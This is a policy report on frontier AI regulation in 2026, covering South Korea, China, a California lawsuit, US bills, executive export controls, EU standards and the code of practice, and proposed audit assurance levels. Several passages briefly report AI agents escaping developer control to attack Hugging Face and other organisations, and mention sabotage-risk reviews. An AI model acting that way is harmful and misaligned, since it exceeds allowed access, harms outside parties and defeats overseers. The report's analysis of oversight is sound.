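South Korea's National Assembly merged 19 bills into its AI Basic Act and passed it in December 2024. Since January 2026, developers of very large models have had to identify and reduce risks throughout a model's life and keep a system for monitoring accidents. The law also covers the labelling of AI-generated content and the use of AI in sensitive areas such as medical care. The maximum fine is 30 million won, or roughly $20,000, and the government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year. That sum is very small for a frontier developer, so compliance probably depends on companies wanting good relations with the Korean government.

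China was the fastest because a government agency wrote its rules and no legislature had to vote on them. The Cyberspace Administration published draft measures on generative AI in April 2023, and the final version took effect four months later. Companies must pass a security assessment and register before launching public services that could influence opinion. The first chatbots had approval by the end of August. The James Madison Institute, an American free-market think tank, describes the result as a government veto over which AI products citizens can use and what those products may output. Officials have real authority over releases, but they have used it largely to control political content, and the measures exempt systems that a company does not offer to the public. China's speed is therefore weak evidence about how fast a government can build oversight of catastrophic risks.

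### California's suit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco over the Hugging Face attack, under laws much older than those written for frontier models. The suit appears to be the first by any US state against a developer over the attack, according to a BBC report cited in Bot Mutiny's *California Sues OpenAI Over Hugging Face Attack* (2026).

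California Attorney General Bonta's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on the state's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and on the law of public nuisance, which lets public officials act against conduct that endangers a whole community, such as pollution. Bonta alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and that its testing put anyone with an internet-connected computer at risk.

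According to the complaint, the attack lasted about two and a half days and involved hundreds of agents, and OpenAI learned of it only when Hugging Face contacted the company. The complaint also alleges that OpenAI has admitted to losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing. No court has yet examined these allegations. OpenAI's spokesman replied that the suit appears to single the company out over a problem that every major laboratory has identified, and pointed to the technical reports and stronger safeguards that followed the attack (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

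The complaint's title does not name SB 53, although the law had been in force for more than ten months. This may be partly because SB 53 provides for fines, whereas Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them. SB 53 also defines most critical safety incidents by death, injury or catastrophic damage, and the Hugging Face attack does not easily fit that definition. SB 53 could still come into the case, because the Unfair Competition Law treats breaches of other laws as unlawful practices.

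Bonta went to court about four months after the attack, far sooner than a legislature could have passed a new law. A judgment may take much longer. California counties and cities sued paint makers over lead paint under public nuisance law in 2000, and the case settled in 2019. A judge could order interim measures against OpenAI well before a final ruling, but the order would bind only that company.

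The complaint also accuses OpenAI of answering subpoenas with little more than blog posts, other public material and redacted messages. If that is true, a prosecutor with subpoena power had much the same difficulty as the EU's AI Office in finding out what happened inside a developer.

### Bills in the US Congress

Congress has passed no law on frontier AI. In mid-September 2026, no AI safety bill had enough support to reach a vote by the full House or Senate before the November elections, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026). House Speaker Mike Johnson said that AI companies "can self-police, they can self-regulate". President Trump opposed new restrictions and wrote that the government already had "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power over these companies".

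The number of bills is a poor measure of progress. Many entries in Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026) concern problems other than frontier risk, such as using AI to impersonate people for fraud. The proposals that do address frontier risk would put different parts of government in charge. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal want the Energy Department to run a testing programme, while Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran would let the Department of Homeland Security order shutdowns. Mills reports that a bill from Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner would create an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department, with penalties of up to $250,000 per violation per day.

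Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, published principles in October that include standards from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, continuous testing and independent audits. According to Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026), the principles had no legislative text and left penalties for later negotiation.

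The FRONTIER Act has the longest history of the main proposals. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, circulated a 269-page draft called the Great American AI Act in June 2026. Seven weeks later, on 23 July, they introduced its core as a bill, which *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* considered fast for Congress on any subject. The July text applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations (Restrepo, 2026, *The FRONTIER Act Explained*). Large developers would have to publish a safety framework and follow it, as in California, and report incidents to the Commerce Department. The very largest would also have to hire private verifiers, licensed by the department, to check their work continuously.

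Much of the argument was about the draft's clause blocking state laws on AI model development for three years (Future of Privacy Forum, *Frontier AI Goes Federal*). Developers would have had one set of rules to follow, but states could have lost the only frontier laws in the country. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the draft the best federal framework yet proposed but judged it worse than nothing as written because it would block state laws. Brendan Steinhauser, of the Alliance for Secure AI, told ArcaMax that a national standard should be at least as protective as the state laws it overrides.

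The critics made headway in the autumn, when more lawmakers turned to AI safety. By early December, Trahan had revised FRONTIER, and other lawmakers had made two stronger proposals. Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Republican Celeste Maloy proposed the SAFE AI Act, which Jacobs called "a floor – not a ceiling" for the states (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Senator Adam Schiff, a Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) found in *The strongest AI bills yet* that none of the three would override stronger state laws.

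All three would put a new regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

| Bill | Who tests | Who can block a release | When duties begin |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER (revised) | Independent verifiers | The federal government, but without binding federal safety standards | Partly depends on rules and licences that the Commerce Department must first issue |
| SAFE AI | Government evaluators working inside the companies | The Commerce Secretary | Emergency orders almost at once, most other measures after 18 months |
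| MONITOR | Independent verifiers | The regulator, because no model could go on sale without approval | Depends on setting up a licensing system |

SAFE would regulate companies' internal work the most. Government evaluators would test a model before release and also before the developer used it internally, a situation the AI Act may miss. Developers would be liable for unintended actions their models take against outsiders. The Commerce Department's AI centre could also limit how fast a developer's models improve and require a minimum of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues say this would in effect let the centre ban fully automated AI research.

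MONITOR has the simplest rule for releases, since developers must wait for approval. FRONTIER would require less of the government, which would not need to hire hundreds of testers. In a statement published by Capitol Releases, Andrew Freedman of Fathom, which promotes independent verification, argued that competing verifiers could keep up with the technology better than fixed rules could. He may be right about speed, but without binding safety standards, each verifier would have to decide how much risk is too much.

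Hashim and colleagues consider SAFE's biggest problem to be the 18-month delay between the bill's passage and the start of most duties. At the pace that Britain's institute reported in February, the length of cyber tasks that AI can complete alone would grow at least twelvefold in that time. Some delay is hard to avoid, because the department would need to write standards and hire evaluators who can work inside a frontier laboratory before it could enforce the duties. The emergency power is a sensible way to cover the gap if the government can recognise an emergency.

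Passing SAFE could take longer than the delay before most of its measures begin. The current Congress ends in early January 2027, and any bill it has not passed by then will lapse, including the one that would write the Commerce Department's AI centre into law. Sponsors will have to reintroduce their bills in a Congress that Democrats control, and the president could veto whatever it passes. Even if SAFE became law in June 2027, most of its measures would not begin until December 2028, a few weeks before Trump's term ends.

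### The executive route

The Trump administration acted much faster. On 2 June 2026 the president signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. It gave officials 60 days to set up a secret test of models' hacking abilities and to design a voluntary framework for early access. The director of the National Security Agency would decide which models were capable enough to be "covered frontier models". Their developers could then let the government examine them for up to 30 days before sharing them with other trusted partners. The order stated that this part did not authorise mandatory licensing.

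The order could hardly have created a compulsory permit scheme. An article in Just Security pointed out that the order relied on no statute, and that courts would quickly block such a scheme without one.

Ten days later, on 12 June, the Commerce Department used a law that does give it power to compel. It ordered Anthropic to suspend access to its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for every foreign national, including those living in the United States. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that Anthropic switched both models off for all customers to be sure of complying. The decision took effect in about a day.

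The government did not publish the order. According to HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls*, the government issued it under a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies. The Commerce Department often sends private letters to companies that export chips to China, but Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* found no precedent for one this broad.

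Anthropic and the government gave different reasons for the controls. Anthropic said the government was worried about ways to bypass the models' safeguards, and that the weaknesses were minor and common to other models. A senior official blamed the company's "recklessness" in responding to the problems, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. On 30 June, 18 days after imposing the controls, the department lifted them with another letter, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026).

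On 26 June, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners at the government's request, although it had intended to open the model to everyone. The government approved the wider launch in early July. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* lists these steps and concludes that the framework is voluntary in name only, since every developer had seen what happened to Anthropic. The think tank is on the left, but *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation on the right, had reached the same conclusion in June.

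### What the speed is worth

Judged by results alone, the executive branch's oversight had matured faster than that of any Western legislature. Within about five weeks of the order, the executive branch had taken one developer's best models off the market and delayed another's launch. The frontier-model rules of the EU, California and New York have had no comparable effect that is publicly known.

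Some specialists also saw Trump's executive order as the beginning of a proper system. A commentary in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Assessing Trump's Executive Order on AI Oversight* called the order an important first step but warned that it would be hard to define which models it covers. Olaizola Rosenblat (2026), in *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, thought it had the structure a workable regime would need and regretted only that it was not mandatory. Even the Center for American Progress conceded that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same.

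But the administration finished its framework in early August and declined to publish it. By October, outsiders still did not know which models it covered or who had been allowed to read it, as Conner (2026) noted in *The Many Open Questions*. They also did not know whether it prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments. That matters to Britain, whose institute temporarily lost access to new models after the White House's request in September. Protect Democracy, a legal advocacy group, has sued for information about the framework, as Allen (2026) explains in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*.

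Keeping the exact hacking tests secret is reasonable, because a developer that knew them could train a model to pass them, and a published list of dangerous abilities might help attackers. These reasons do not justify hiding which models need a test or how a developer can appeal. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* suggests keeping the tests classified but publishing a simple threshold of computing power or capability, so that developers at least know whether they are under review.

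Secret rules also make it hard to tell a safety decision from a political one. The administration had been in a dispute with Anthropic for months, partly over the military use of its models. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* suggested that the controls may have been a way to punish the company, and called them arbitrary licensing after the fact. The James Madison Institute warned that an administration able to hold back a company's revenue can demand other concessions, including over its models' output. None of this proves a political motive in June, but the government could not show there wasn't one because it had published no criteria to check the decision against. Axios' *AI+ Government* called the wider pattern of case-by-case interventions without clear rules a "shadow AI policy".

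The gain in safety is also uncertain, because the public does not know what Anthropic changed, if anything, before the controls ended. An export control does little about the danger of misuse at home, since it restricts foreigners and an American criminal can misuse a hacking tool just as easily. Everyone lost access only because Anthropic chose to switch the models off completely.

The June episode shows that the American government already had a strong legal power, was willing to use it, and could do so quickly. It is much weaker evidence of mature oversight, because nobody outside the government can predict when officials will use the power again or check that they used it for a good reason. The Center for American Progress wants Congress to allow temporary restrictions on dangerous models, with mandatory disclosure and court review. MONITOR would go further and turn the present practice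 into a public licensing system.

A statute would also be harder to undo than an executive order. Legislators can weaken a law, as happened in New York before the law's duties took effect, but they have to vote for the change, and the public can read the new text. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to tell the government about their safety tests, and Trump revoked it 15 months later when he returned to office. Trump's successor could revoke the June order in January 2029.

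## Technical standards

The AI Act leaves open which tests developers of the most capable models should run and what result is good enough. Technical standards are supposed to supply those details. Once the Commission cites a European standard in the Official Journal, where the EU publishes its laws, companies that follow it are presumed to comply with the law. *The European approach to regulating AI through technical standards* traces this design to the EU's product-safety rules and contrasts it with earlier digital laws such as the General Data Protection Regulation.

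By October 2026 the EU had one harmonised standard for the AI Act. It covers quality management at companies that offer high-risk systems, such as hiring software. No European or international standard yet limits how dangerous a frontier model may be.

### How a committee makes a standard

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) run a joint committee on AI. Their European counterparts, CEN and CENELEC, have another, called JTC 21. The members are national standards bodies, such as Germany's DIN, which send experts from companies, universities and other organisations. Procedures differ in detail, but AI Standards Hub's *Standards at a glance* describes six stages that all standards bodies share.

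An ISO standard starts as a proposal, which the national bodies vote on for three months. To pass, it needs a simple majority and at least five countries willing to nominate experts. A working group then writes drafts until its experts agree. The wider committee usually has eight weeks to comment on a draft, though it can skip this step. In the public enquiry that follows, translators get eight weeks, and the national bodies then have 12 weeks to consult people at home, vote and comment. The working group deals with the comments, sometimes holds a final eight-week vote, and publishes the standard.

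Developing a standard can take up to 36 months, according to *Opplæringstrinn II*, a training course from Standard Norge, Norway's standards body. Voting and translation usually take no more than 48 weeks of that. Experts spend most of the remaining time writing and trying to agree, so shorter ballots would save only a few months.

Harmonised standards take longer because the Commission has to write a formal request before the drafting and review the result afterwards. CEN-CENELEC reported that in 2024 the request took 1.7 years on average and the drafting 3.1 to 4.4 years, for a total of 4.8 to 6.1 years before the final review. The two bodies published these figures to show that the Commission shares responsibility for delays, so they had a reason to emphasise the time taken by the request, but their own drafting also takes more than three years on average.

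### Management standards and performance standards

The best-known AI standard, ISO/IEC 42001, came out in December 2023 and covers how an organisation manages its AI work. To comply, a company needs a policy, named people in charge, a procedure for assessing risks, records, and regular reviews. A certifier checks that the procedures exist and that staff follow them. A companion standard, ISO/IEC 42006, has set requirements for certifiers since 2025.

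Anthropic announced its ISO/IEC 42001 certification in January 2025, the year before one of its models broke into three outside organisations. The certification could still have been correct, because the standard sets no limit on what a model may be able to do or how often its safeguards may fail. A company could accept a very high risk and still meet the standard if it followed its own procedure and kept good records.

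A performance standard sets a result that a product must achieve, such as a limit on how many milligrams of a pollutant a car may emit per kilometre. A standard for a frontier model might require its safeguards to stop all but one in 10,000 attempts to get help with a biological weapon. It would also have to specify the attackers' skill, tools and time.

Europe's draft standard on AI risk management, prEN 18228, "does not specify acceptable risk levels", though DIN describes it as requiring providers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk. One reason is that no single figure would suit everything the standard covers, such as hiring software and medical devices. Another is that how much harm a society should accept is a political choice, which a committee of engineers has no mandate to make. In the older industries that Özcan examined, government agencies usually make that choice.

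Even if a government set a numerical standard for frontier AI, engineers would have trouble testing whether a model met it. Different teams can get very different results from the same model, depending on the software tools they give it, how many attempts they allow and how hard they try to bring out its abilities. Tests of the same car, by contrast, should give nearly the same reading in any laboratory.

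The tests also go out of date. Drafting a standard takes 3.1 years on average. In that time, the length of cyber tasks AI can complete alone would grow about 25-fold or more than 170-fold, at the two rates Britain's AI Security Institute reported. If a committee fixed a test of cyber ability at the start of drafting, every new model might pass it by publication, or every one might fail it, and the result would no longer separate safe models from dangerous ones.

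China's rules show that performance standards for AI are possible when the measure is simple. Under its 2024 security requirements for generative AI services, companies must test a service on at least 1,000 questions drawn from a test bank and reach a pass rate of at least 90%. The service must also refuse at least 95% of the questions it should decline. These tests cover forbidden content, much of it political, and a person can judge each answer in a few seconds. But finding out whether a model can break into a well-defended network may take weeks.

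Management standards go out of date more slowly, because a sensible procedure for approving a release stays sensible when models improve. They also give an inspector documents to examine. They are a useful base for frontier AI, but a regulator can't use them to decide whether a particular model is safe enough.

### Europe's late standards

The European Commission had been discussing AI standards with European standards bodies since it proposed the AI Act in April 2021, according to the JRC, its research centre. In May 2023, a year before the Act's adoption, it formally asked two of them, CEN and CENELEC, for standards on high-risk systems. It set a deadline of April 2025 (European Parliament Research, *AI Act*, 2025), which allowed 23 months for work that normally takes at least 37. CEN and CENELEC missed that deadline, and in June 2025 the Commission extended it to August, which they also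 missed.

Part of the delay came from JTC 21's decision in 2024 not to write its standards on risk management and trustworthiness jointly with ISO and IEC. The *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2024), from the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC), attributes the decision to the specificities of the European context. The Act aims to protect people's health, safety and fundamental rights, while many management standards help an organisation protect itself. The European draft explicitly excludes risks to the organisation. Adopting an international text would probably have been quicker, but it might not have met the Act's requirements.

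In October 2025 the boards of CEN and CENELEC took what they called exceptional measures to have the standards ready by the end of 2026. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes a small group of experts who would finish the six most delayed drafts. The bodies could also publish a draft without a final vote if it passed its public enquiry. Two weeks earlier they had paused new AI projects unrelated to the Commission's request, according to ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025).

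These measures saved time but lowered quality somewhat. When the bodies skip the final vote, they put off dealing with comments from the enquiry until the next version, so they may publish a standard with a flaw that someone has already pointed out. A few people now write text that a much larger group used to negotiate, though the working groups still see every draft and anyone can take part in the enquiry through a national body.

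Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that monitors lobbying, complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, about the transparency and inclusiveness of the process for developing EU AI standards. On 27 November 2026 the ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission to improve transparency, according to the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026). Reading a draft standard can also be expensive. DIN's *AI Risk Management* (2026) lists the German and English version of prEN 18228 from €173.40.

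The first standard, EN 18286, came out in July 2026. It helps companies meet the Act's requirement for a quality management system. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) says it "changes everything". According to Digital Policy Alert, the Commission cited the standard in the Official Journal on 14 October, about 41 months after the original request. The other main standards were still to come.

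| Subject | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Quality management (EN 18286) | Published in July, harmonised since October |
| Risk management (prEN 18228) | Public enquiry in Germany closed on 11 November |
| Cybersecurity (prEN 18282) | Reached the enquiry stage in May, more than eight months behind schedule |
| Logging, transparency and human oversight (prEN 18229, three parts) | In development |
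| Bias, datasets and conformity assessment (prEN 18283, 18284 and 18285) | In development |

The standards bodies will almost certainly miss their end-of-year target for the risk management standard, since EN 18286 took about nine months to go from draft in October 2025 to adoption. The number of published documents suggests more progress. *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg's Portail Qualité, reports that JTC 21 had 18 published standards in July 2026, but these include a report on environmentally sustainable AI and a standard on the competence of AI ethicists.

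The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the law's high-risk duties. The late standards are among the reasons given in its preamble, along with governments' delay in setting up national authorities. The regulation is dated 8 July 2026 and took effect on 27 July, six days before most of the duties would have begun. The start moved from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and law enforcement, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

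The delay gave companies 12 to 16 more months to comply, and industry experts help write the standards. This doesn't show that anyone stalled, but neither the committee nor the companies represented on it faced a penalty for lateness. They have little reason to hurry if a law doesn't apply until its standards are ready. The new regulation reduces that problem somewhat by setting fixed dates, although legislators could move them again.

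CEN plans to make some of the shortcuts permanent. From early 2027, according to CEN's *Improving the EN Development Process*, experts may start drafting while members are still voting on the proposal. The bodies will also be able to publish straight after a successful enquiry, but only if they have considered every comment and made no technical changes. This rule is better than the emergency one, though it will save only months.

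The Omnibus did not change the duties for frontier models, so they took effect without a harmonised standard. By October 2026 the Commission had not requested one. If it began preparing a request in January 2027 and the work went at the average pace, the standard would arrive between late 2031 and early 2033. EN 18286 took only about two years from approved proposal to adoption, which suggests a faster route is possible. At that speed, and if the request took one year, a standard for frontier models could exist in early 2030.

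### The faster substitutes

Developers published their own safety frameworks without waiting for the standards committees. Anthropic published one in September 2023, OpenAI in December, and Google DeepMind in May 2024. Each company names dangerous capabilities, such as substantial help with biological weapons, and describes the level at which a model would need stronger safeguards. It promises to test for those levels and to have the safeguards ready before selling a model that reaches them.

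At an international summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies agreed to publish frameworks of this kind by the next summit, in February 2025. They included Meta, Amazon, Mistral and the Chinese developer Zhipu. The companies promised to define the level at which a risk would become intolerable, and not to develop or release a model if they could not keep its risks below that level. The commitments took far less time to agree than a standard does, and they covered companies on three continents. By the end of 2025 about a dozen companies had published a framework.

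The weakness of these safety rules is that each company writes its own, judges its own compliance and can change the rules when they become inconvenient. In April 2025 OpenAI added a clause that lets it relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. The clause makes commercial sense, but the least careful competitor could lower protection at the others. California's SB 53 makes it harder for companies to ignore their rules, but no harder to weaken them.

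The Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in July 2023, tries to make these practices more consistent. It publishes short papers on subjects such as how to run safety tests and what a framework should contain. The Forum can draw on knowledge that few outsiders have, and it doesn't need national votes to publish. But any strict recommendation would apply to its own members, and nobody enforces the papers' advice.

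In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) began consulting on its AI Risk Management Framework in July 2021 and published it in January 2023. The framework groups an organisation's work into four functions called govern, map, measure and manage. NIST added a guide for generative AI in July 2024. Because a public agency wrote both documents after open consultation, they are more independent than any guidance from the industry. But both are voluntary, apply to organisations of every kind, and set no capability limits for frontier models.

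NIST's framework is voluntary, but Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues argue in *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) that American courts could use it to decide whether a developer was negligent. Courts ask what a reasonable company would have done, even if few companies do it. In a 1932 case, a court found a tugboat's lack of a working radio receiver negligent, although most tugboats had none, because a radio cost little compared with the cargo the tug lost. A developer that ignored NIST's advice could face a similar argument, but only after someone had suffered harm and sued. The framework would also need more detail. Kierans and colleagues want it to require developers to record in writing how they traded risks against other goals, and why.

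### The EU code of practice

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models is the most demanding of the substitutes. The Commission appointed independent experts to lead the drafting, which began on 30 September 2024 with about 1,000 participants. The experts published the final version on 10 July 2025, ten weeks after the Act's deadline. The work took just over nine months, about a quarter of the shortest average drafting time for a harmonised standard.

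The final text has 40 measures on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, according to EPRS (2025), the European Parliament's research service. The safety chapter contains 32 of them and applies only to models with systemic risk. A developer that signs it must write a safety framework and always consider four dangers: cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, loss of human control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It must test each model with up-to-date methods, decide whether the risks are acceptable, protect the model from theft, and send the AI Office a report by the time of release. It must usually bring in outside evaluators as well. It must report serious incidents within two to 15 days, depending on the harm.

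The code still leaves each developer to set its own levels of acceptable risk in advance and explain them to the AI Office. The draft standard for high-risk systems has the same gap, but under the code a regulator sees the explanation and, since August 2026, has been able to act on it.

About two dozen companies had signed the code by August 2025, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. Companies that don't sign must still obey the law and show the AI Office in some other way that they do.

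Signing the code brings less legal protection than following a harmonised standard. According to the Omnibus preamble, codes have "limited legal effect" and give no presumption of conformity, although the European Commission describes codes and standards as similar practical tools. The Omnibus also removed the Commission's power to formally approve the code and make it valid across the EU. A signatory can cite the code when the AI Office asks questions, but the office does not have to accept that as proof of compliance.

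Fast drafting also left parts of the code unclear. One commitment requires developers to decide who oversees, owns, monitors and independently checks each systemic risk. In October 2026, fifteen months after the drafters had finished, the Commission's digital department, DG CNECT, published *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, a report on how to interpret that commitment alone. It draws on the commitment's wording, related law and practice in other dangerous industries to produce a checklist. A standards committee might have settled such questions before publication, but developers would have had no text in the meantime.

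The slower procedure is not clearly more independent either. A formal standard needs the support of many national bodies, which makes it hard for any one company to control the result, but companies send their own employees to write it. The code's drafters were mostly academics and other outside experts, although campaigners complained that developers had separate workshops with them. For frontier AI, the code looks like the better option so far, because it covers the most serious risks and was finished before the duties began. But it lacks a shared way to measure whether a developer has done enough.

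### One requirement, from company to standard

The requirement to test whether a model can carry out cyberattacks began as company practice. Under the 2025 version of OpenAI's framework, a model reaches the "high" level if it could automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or find and exploit important weaknesses on its own. Google DeepMind uses different levels and wording. The companies choose the tasks, run most of the tests and interpret the results, so two companies could reach different conclusions about equally capable models.

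They also decide how to contain the test. After the Hugging Face attack, a complete requirement would have to cover containment as well as the score.

The code of practice extended the requirement. Signatories must now include cyberattacks in their assessments and give the AI Office their methods and results. But the code does not specify a set of tasks or a score at which a developer must withhold a model.

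No formal standard covers the use of AI models to break into other systems. StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence* describes Europe's draft standard on AI cybersecurity, which is about protecting high-risk systems from attackers, such as people who tamper with training data. A model that is well protected in this way could still be an excellent tool for attacking other systems. Even this draft went to public enquiry in May 2026, against a due date of August 2025, according to iTeh Standards' *prEN 18282*.

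A future standard could age more slowly if it fixed only the test method: how much time and computing power the model gets, which tools it may use, how the testers isolate it, and what they must report. A public body with its own testers, such as a safety institute, could then replace the tasks and adjust the limits every few months. For now, developers that signed the code have to test for cyberattack capability and explain themselves to a regulator, but each still decides what counts as too dangerous.

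## Independent audits

Developers still judge most of their own safety work, and an independent audit could give outsiders a reason to trust the results. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, January 2026) contains the most detailed proposal for such audits. According to the paper, auditing as it defines the term did not yet exist, although a small field of outside testers had begun some of the work.

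Miles Brundage, who used to work on policy at OpenAI, leads AVERI, a nonprofit that promotes AI auditing. Several of his co-authors work for testing organisations, such as METR and Apollo Research, that would get more work if audits became routine. The paper's estimates of cost and readiness may therefore be optimistic.

### How an audit would work

The auditor and the developer first agree on the scope. Brundage and colleagues want audits to cover deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by AI systems, theft or tampering, and social harms such as emotional dependence on a chatbot. They checked this list against the latest 300 entries in the AI Incident Database, a public record of AI failures, and found that the list covered every seriously harmful case involving frontier AI. They left out wider changes such as economic upheaval, which are hard to trace to one company's decisions.

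They also want auditors to examine the whole company, because an accurate audit of one model can still mislead. A developer may guard its public chatbot well while its staff use a stronger version with fewer safeguards. It may loosen a filter the week after the audit. A model that refuses harmful requests in a chat may carry them out when other software lets it work through many small steps. And a thief who copies the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, can run it without the public service's safeguards.

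The next step is to give auditors access that customers don't have. They need a version of the model without safeguards to learn what could happen if the safeguards failed. They also need training logs, records of how the company used its computing power, notes of release decisions, and interviews with staff. Because competitors and foreign spies would value much of this material, auditors may have to work on company premises or on monitored laptops, much as advisers do when one company considers buying another.

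Auditors repeat a sample of the company's own tests and add others it has not seen. The company should not watch these tests or keep the questions, since it could train its next model on them. Auditors also check that the tested model is the one customers use, and ask staff whether they followed the written rules when a release was close.

Auditors then have to judge the evidence against the developer's claims and policies, the law, and good practice. This may be the hardest step, because frontier AI still has no detailed standard. If a developer refuses access without a good reason, the auditor should count the refusal against it.

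The company may correct factual errors in the draft report, but the auditor decides the conclusions. The report describes what the audit covered and left out, how confident the auditor is and why, and what the company should fix. Directors, senior executives and sometimes a regulator receive the full text. The public gets a summary that the auditor has confirmed is fair.

The auditor has to keep checking after issuing the report. Governance changes slowly enough for a yearly review, but a new model or a serious incident calls for another review, and software can monitor for daily changes. Brundage and colleagues want a certificate to lapse automatically when something important changes, but they concede that nobody has agreed on how large the change would have to be.

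### Four levels of assurance

The same proposal sets out four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). Each level describes how much confidence an audit can support, so an audit at a high level could still find that a company's safeguards are poor.

| Level | What the auditor sees | What the auditor can conclude | What the auditor can miss | Ready, as judged in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Several versions of one system through a software interface, some internal documents and interviews, over weeks or a few months | The system has no glaring problems | Abilities that take skill to bring out, gaps between documents and practice, any deliberate concealment | Now |
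| AAL-2, moderate | Part of the models' inner workings, samples of logs, safety records, and staff across the company, over months | The company ran its tests as described and followed its release rules in the areas sampled | Problems outside the sample, secret training, sophisticated fraud | Early to mid-2026 |
| AAL-3, high | All models in full, with continuous monitoring and the right to examine anything, over years | The company has not hidden any major training run or release | Tampering with the monitoring itself, collusion, compromised hardware | Possibly early 2027 |
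| AAL-4, very high | Tamper-evident records, hardware checks and surprise inspections, with several independent teams | The company is complying, even if it has tried hard to cheat | Entirely new methods of evasion | Possibly late 2027 |

At AAL-1, the auditor mostly has to believe what the company reports. A typical conclusion would be that three weeks of testing found no evidence that a system can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. Six weeks of testing might have found some, and the company might have a more dangerous model that it did not mention. An AAL-2 auditor relies mainly on first-hand evidence, but still assumes that the company is not actively lying. AAL-4 is for cases where that assumption would be reckless, such as an agreement on AI safety between the United States and China.

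Brundage and colleagues found that AAL-1 was the highest level reached in current practice. They recommended it as the minimum for all frontier AI, with AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They considered AAL-3 very difficult at best and AAL-4 infeasible for now, and the table's dates for both depended on large investments starting soon. Auditors at those levels would have to establish that nobody has withheld anything important. That would be hard because an employee can switch off a safeguard with a small change, or carry a model's weights out of a data centre on a USB stick.

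Cost is a smaller obstacle, because any leading developer can afford the estimated prices. Brundage and colleagues estimate, with very high uncertainty, that an AAL-1 audit costs $300,000 to $600,000, an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, and the two highest levels several million dollars a year.

### What outside assessors saw before 2026

At the end of 2025, most outside assessors had the same access as ordinary customers. A few could test a model before its release, but rarely for more than a few weeks, and sometimes for only days. They also faced low limits on how many questions they could send. Some developers updated a model in the middle of a test, or switched to a weaker version when their servers were busy, without telling the testers.

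Readers had less information for judging the results because contracts with testers were confidential and developers' reports often left out how the testers had worked. Google DeepMind frequently mentioned outside testers without naming them. Brundage and colleagues knew of no outside assessment of any frontier developer's safety culture and no third-party testing of a Chinese model before release.

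A paper whose co-authors included employees of METR, a nonprofit that studies what AI systems can do on their own, counted one of METR's own reviews among the first AAL-1 audits. The review covered Anthropic's report on the risk that its models would sabotage people's work. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic shared drafts both with and without redactions, so METR could judge whether the public version left out anything important.

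### Closer access in 2026

In February and March 2026, METR assessed the risks from AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used internally. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* states that each company provided its most capable internal models and the raw text in which they reason before answering. In January, Brundage and colleagues had written that outside assessors rarely, if ever, saw such text.

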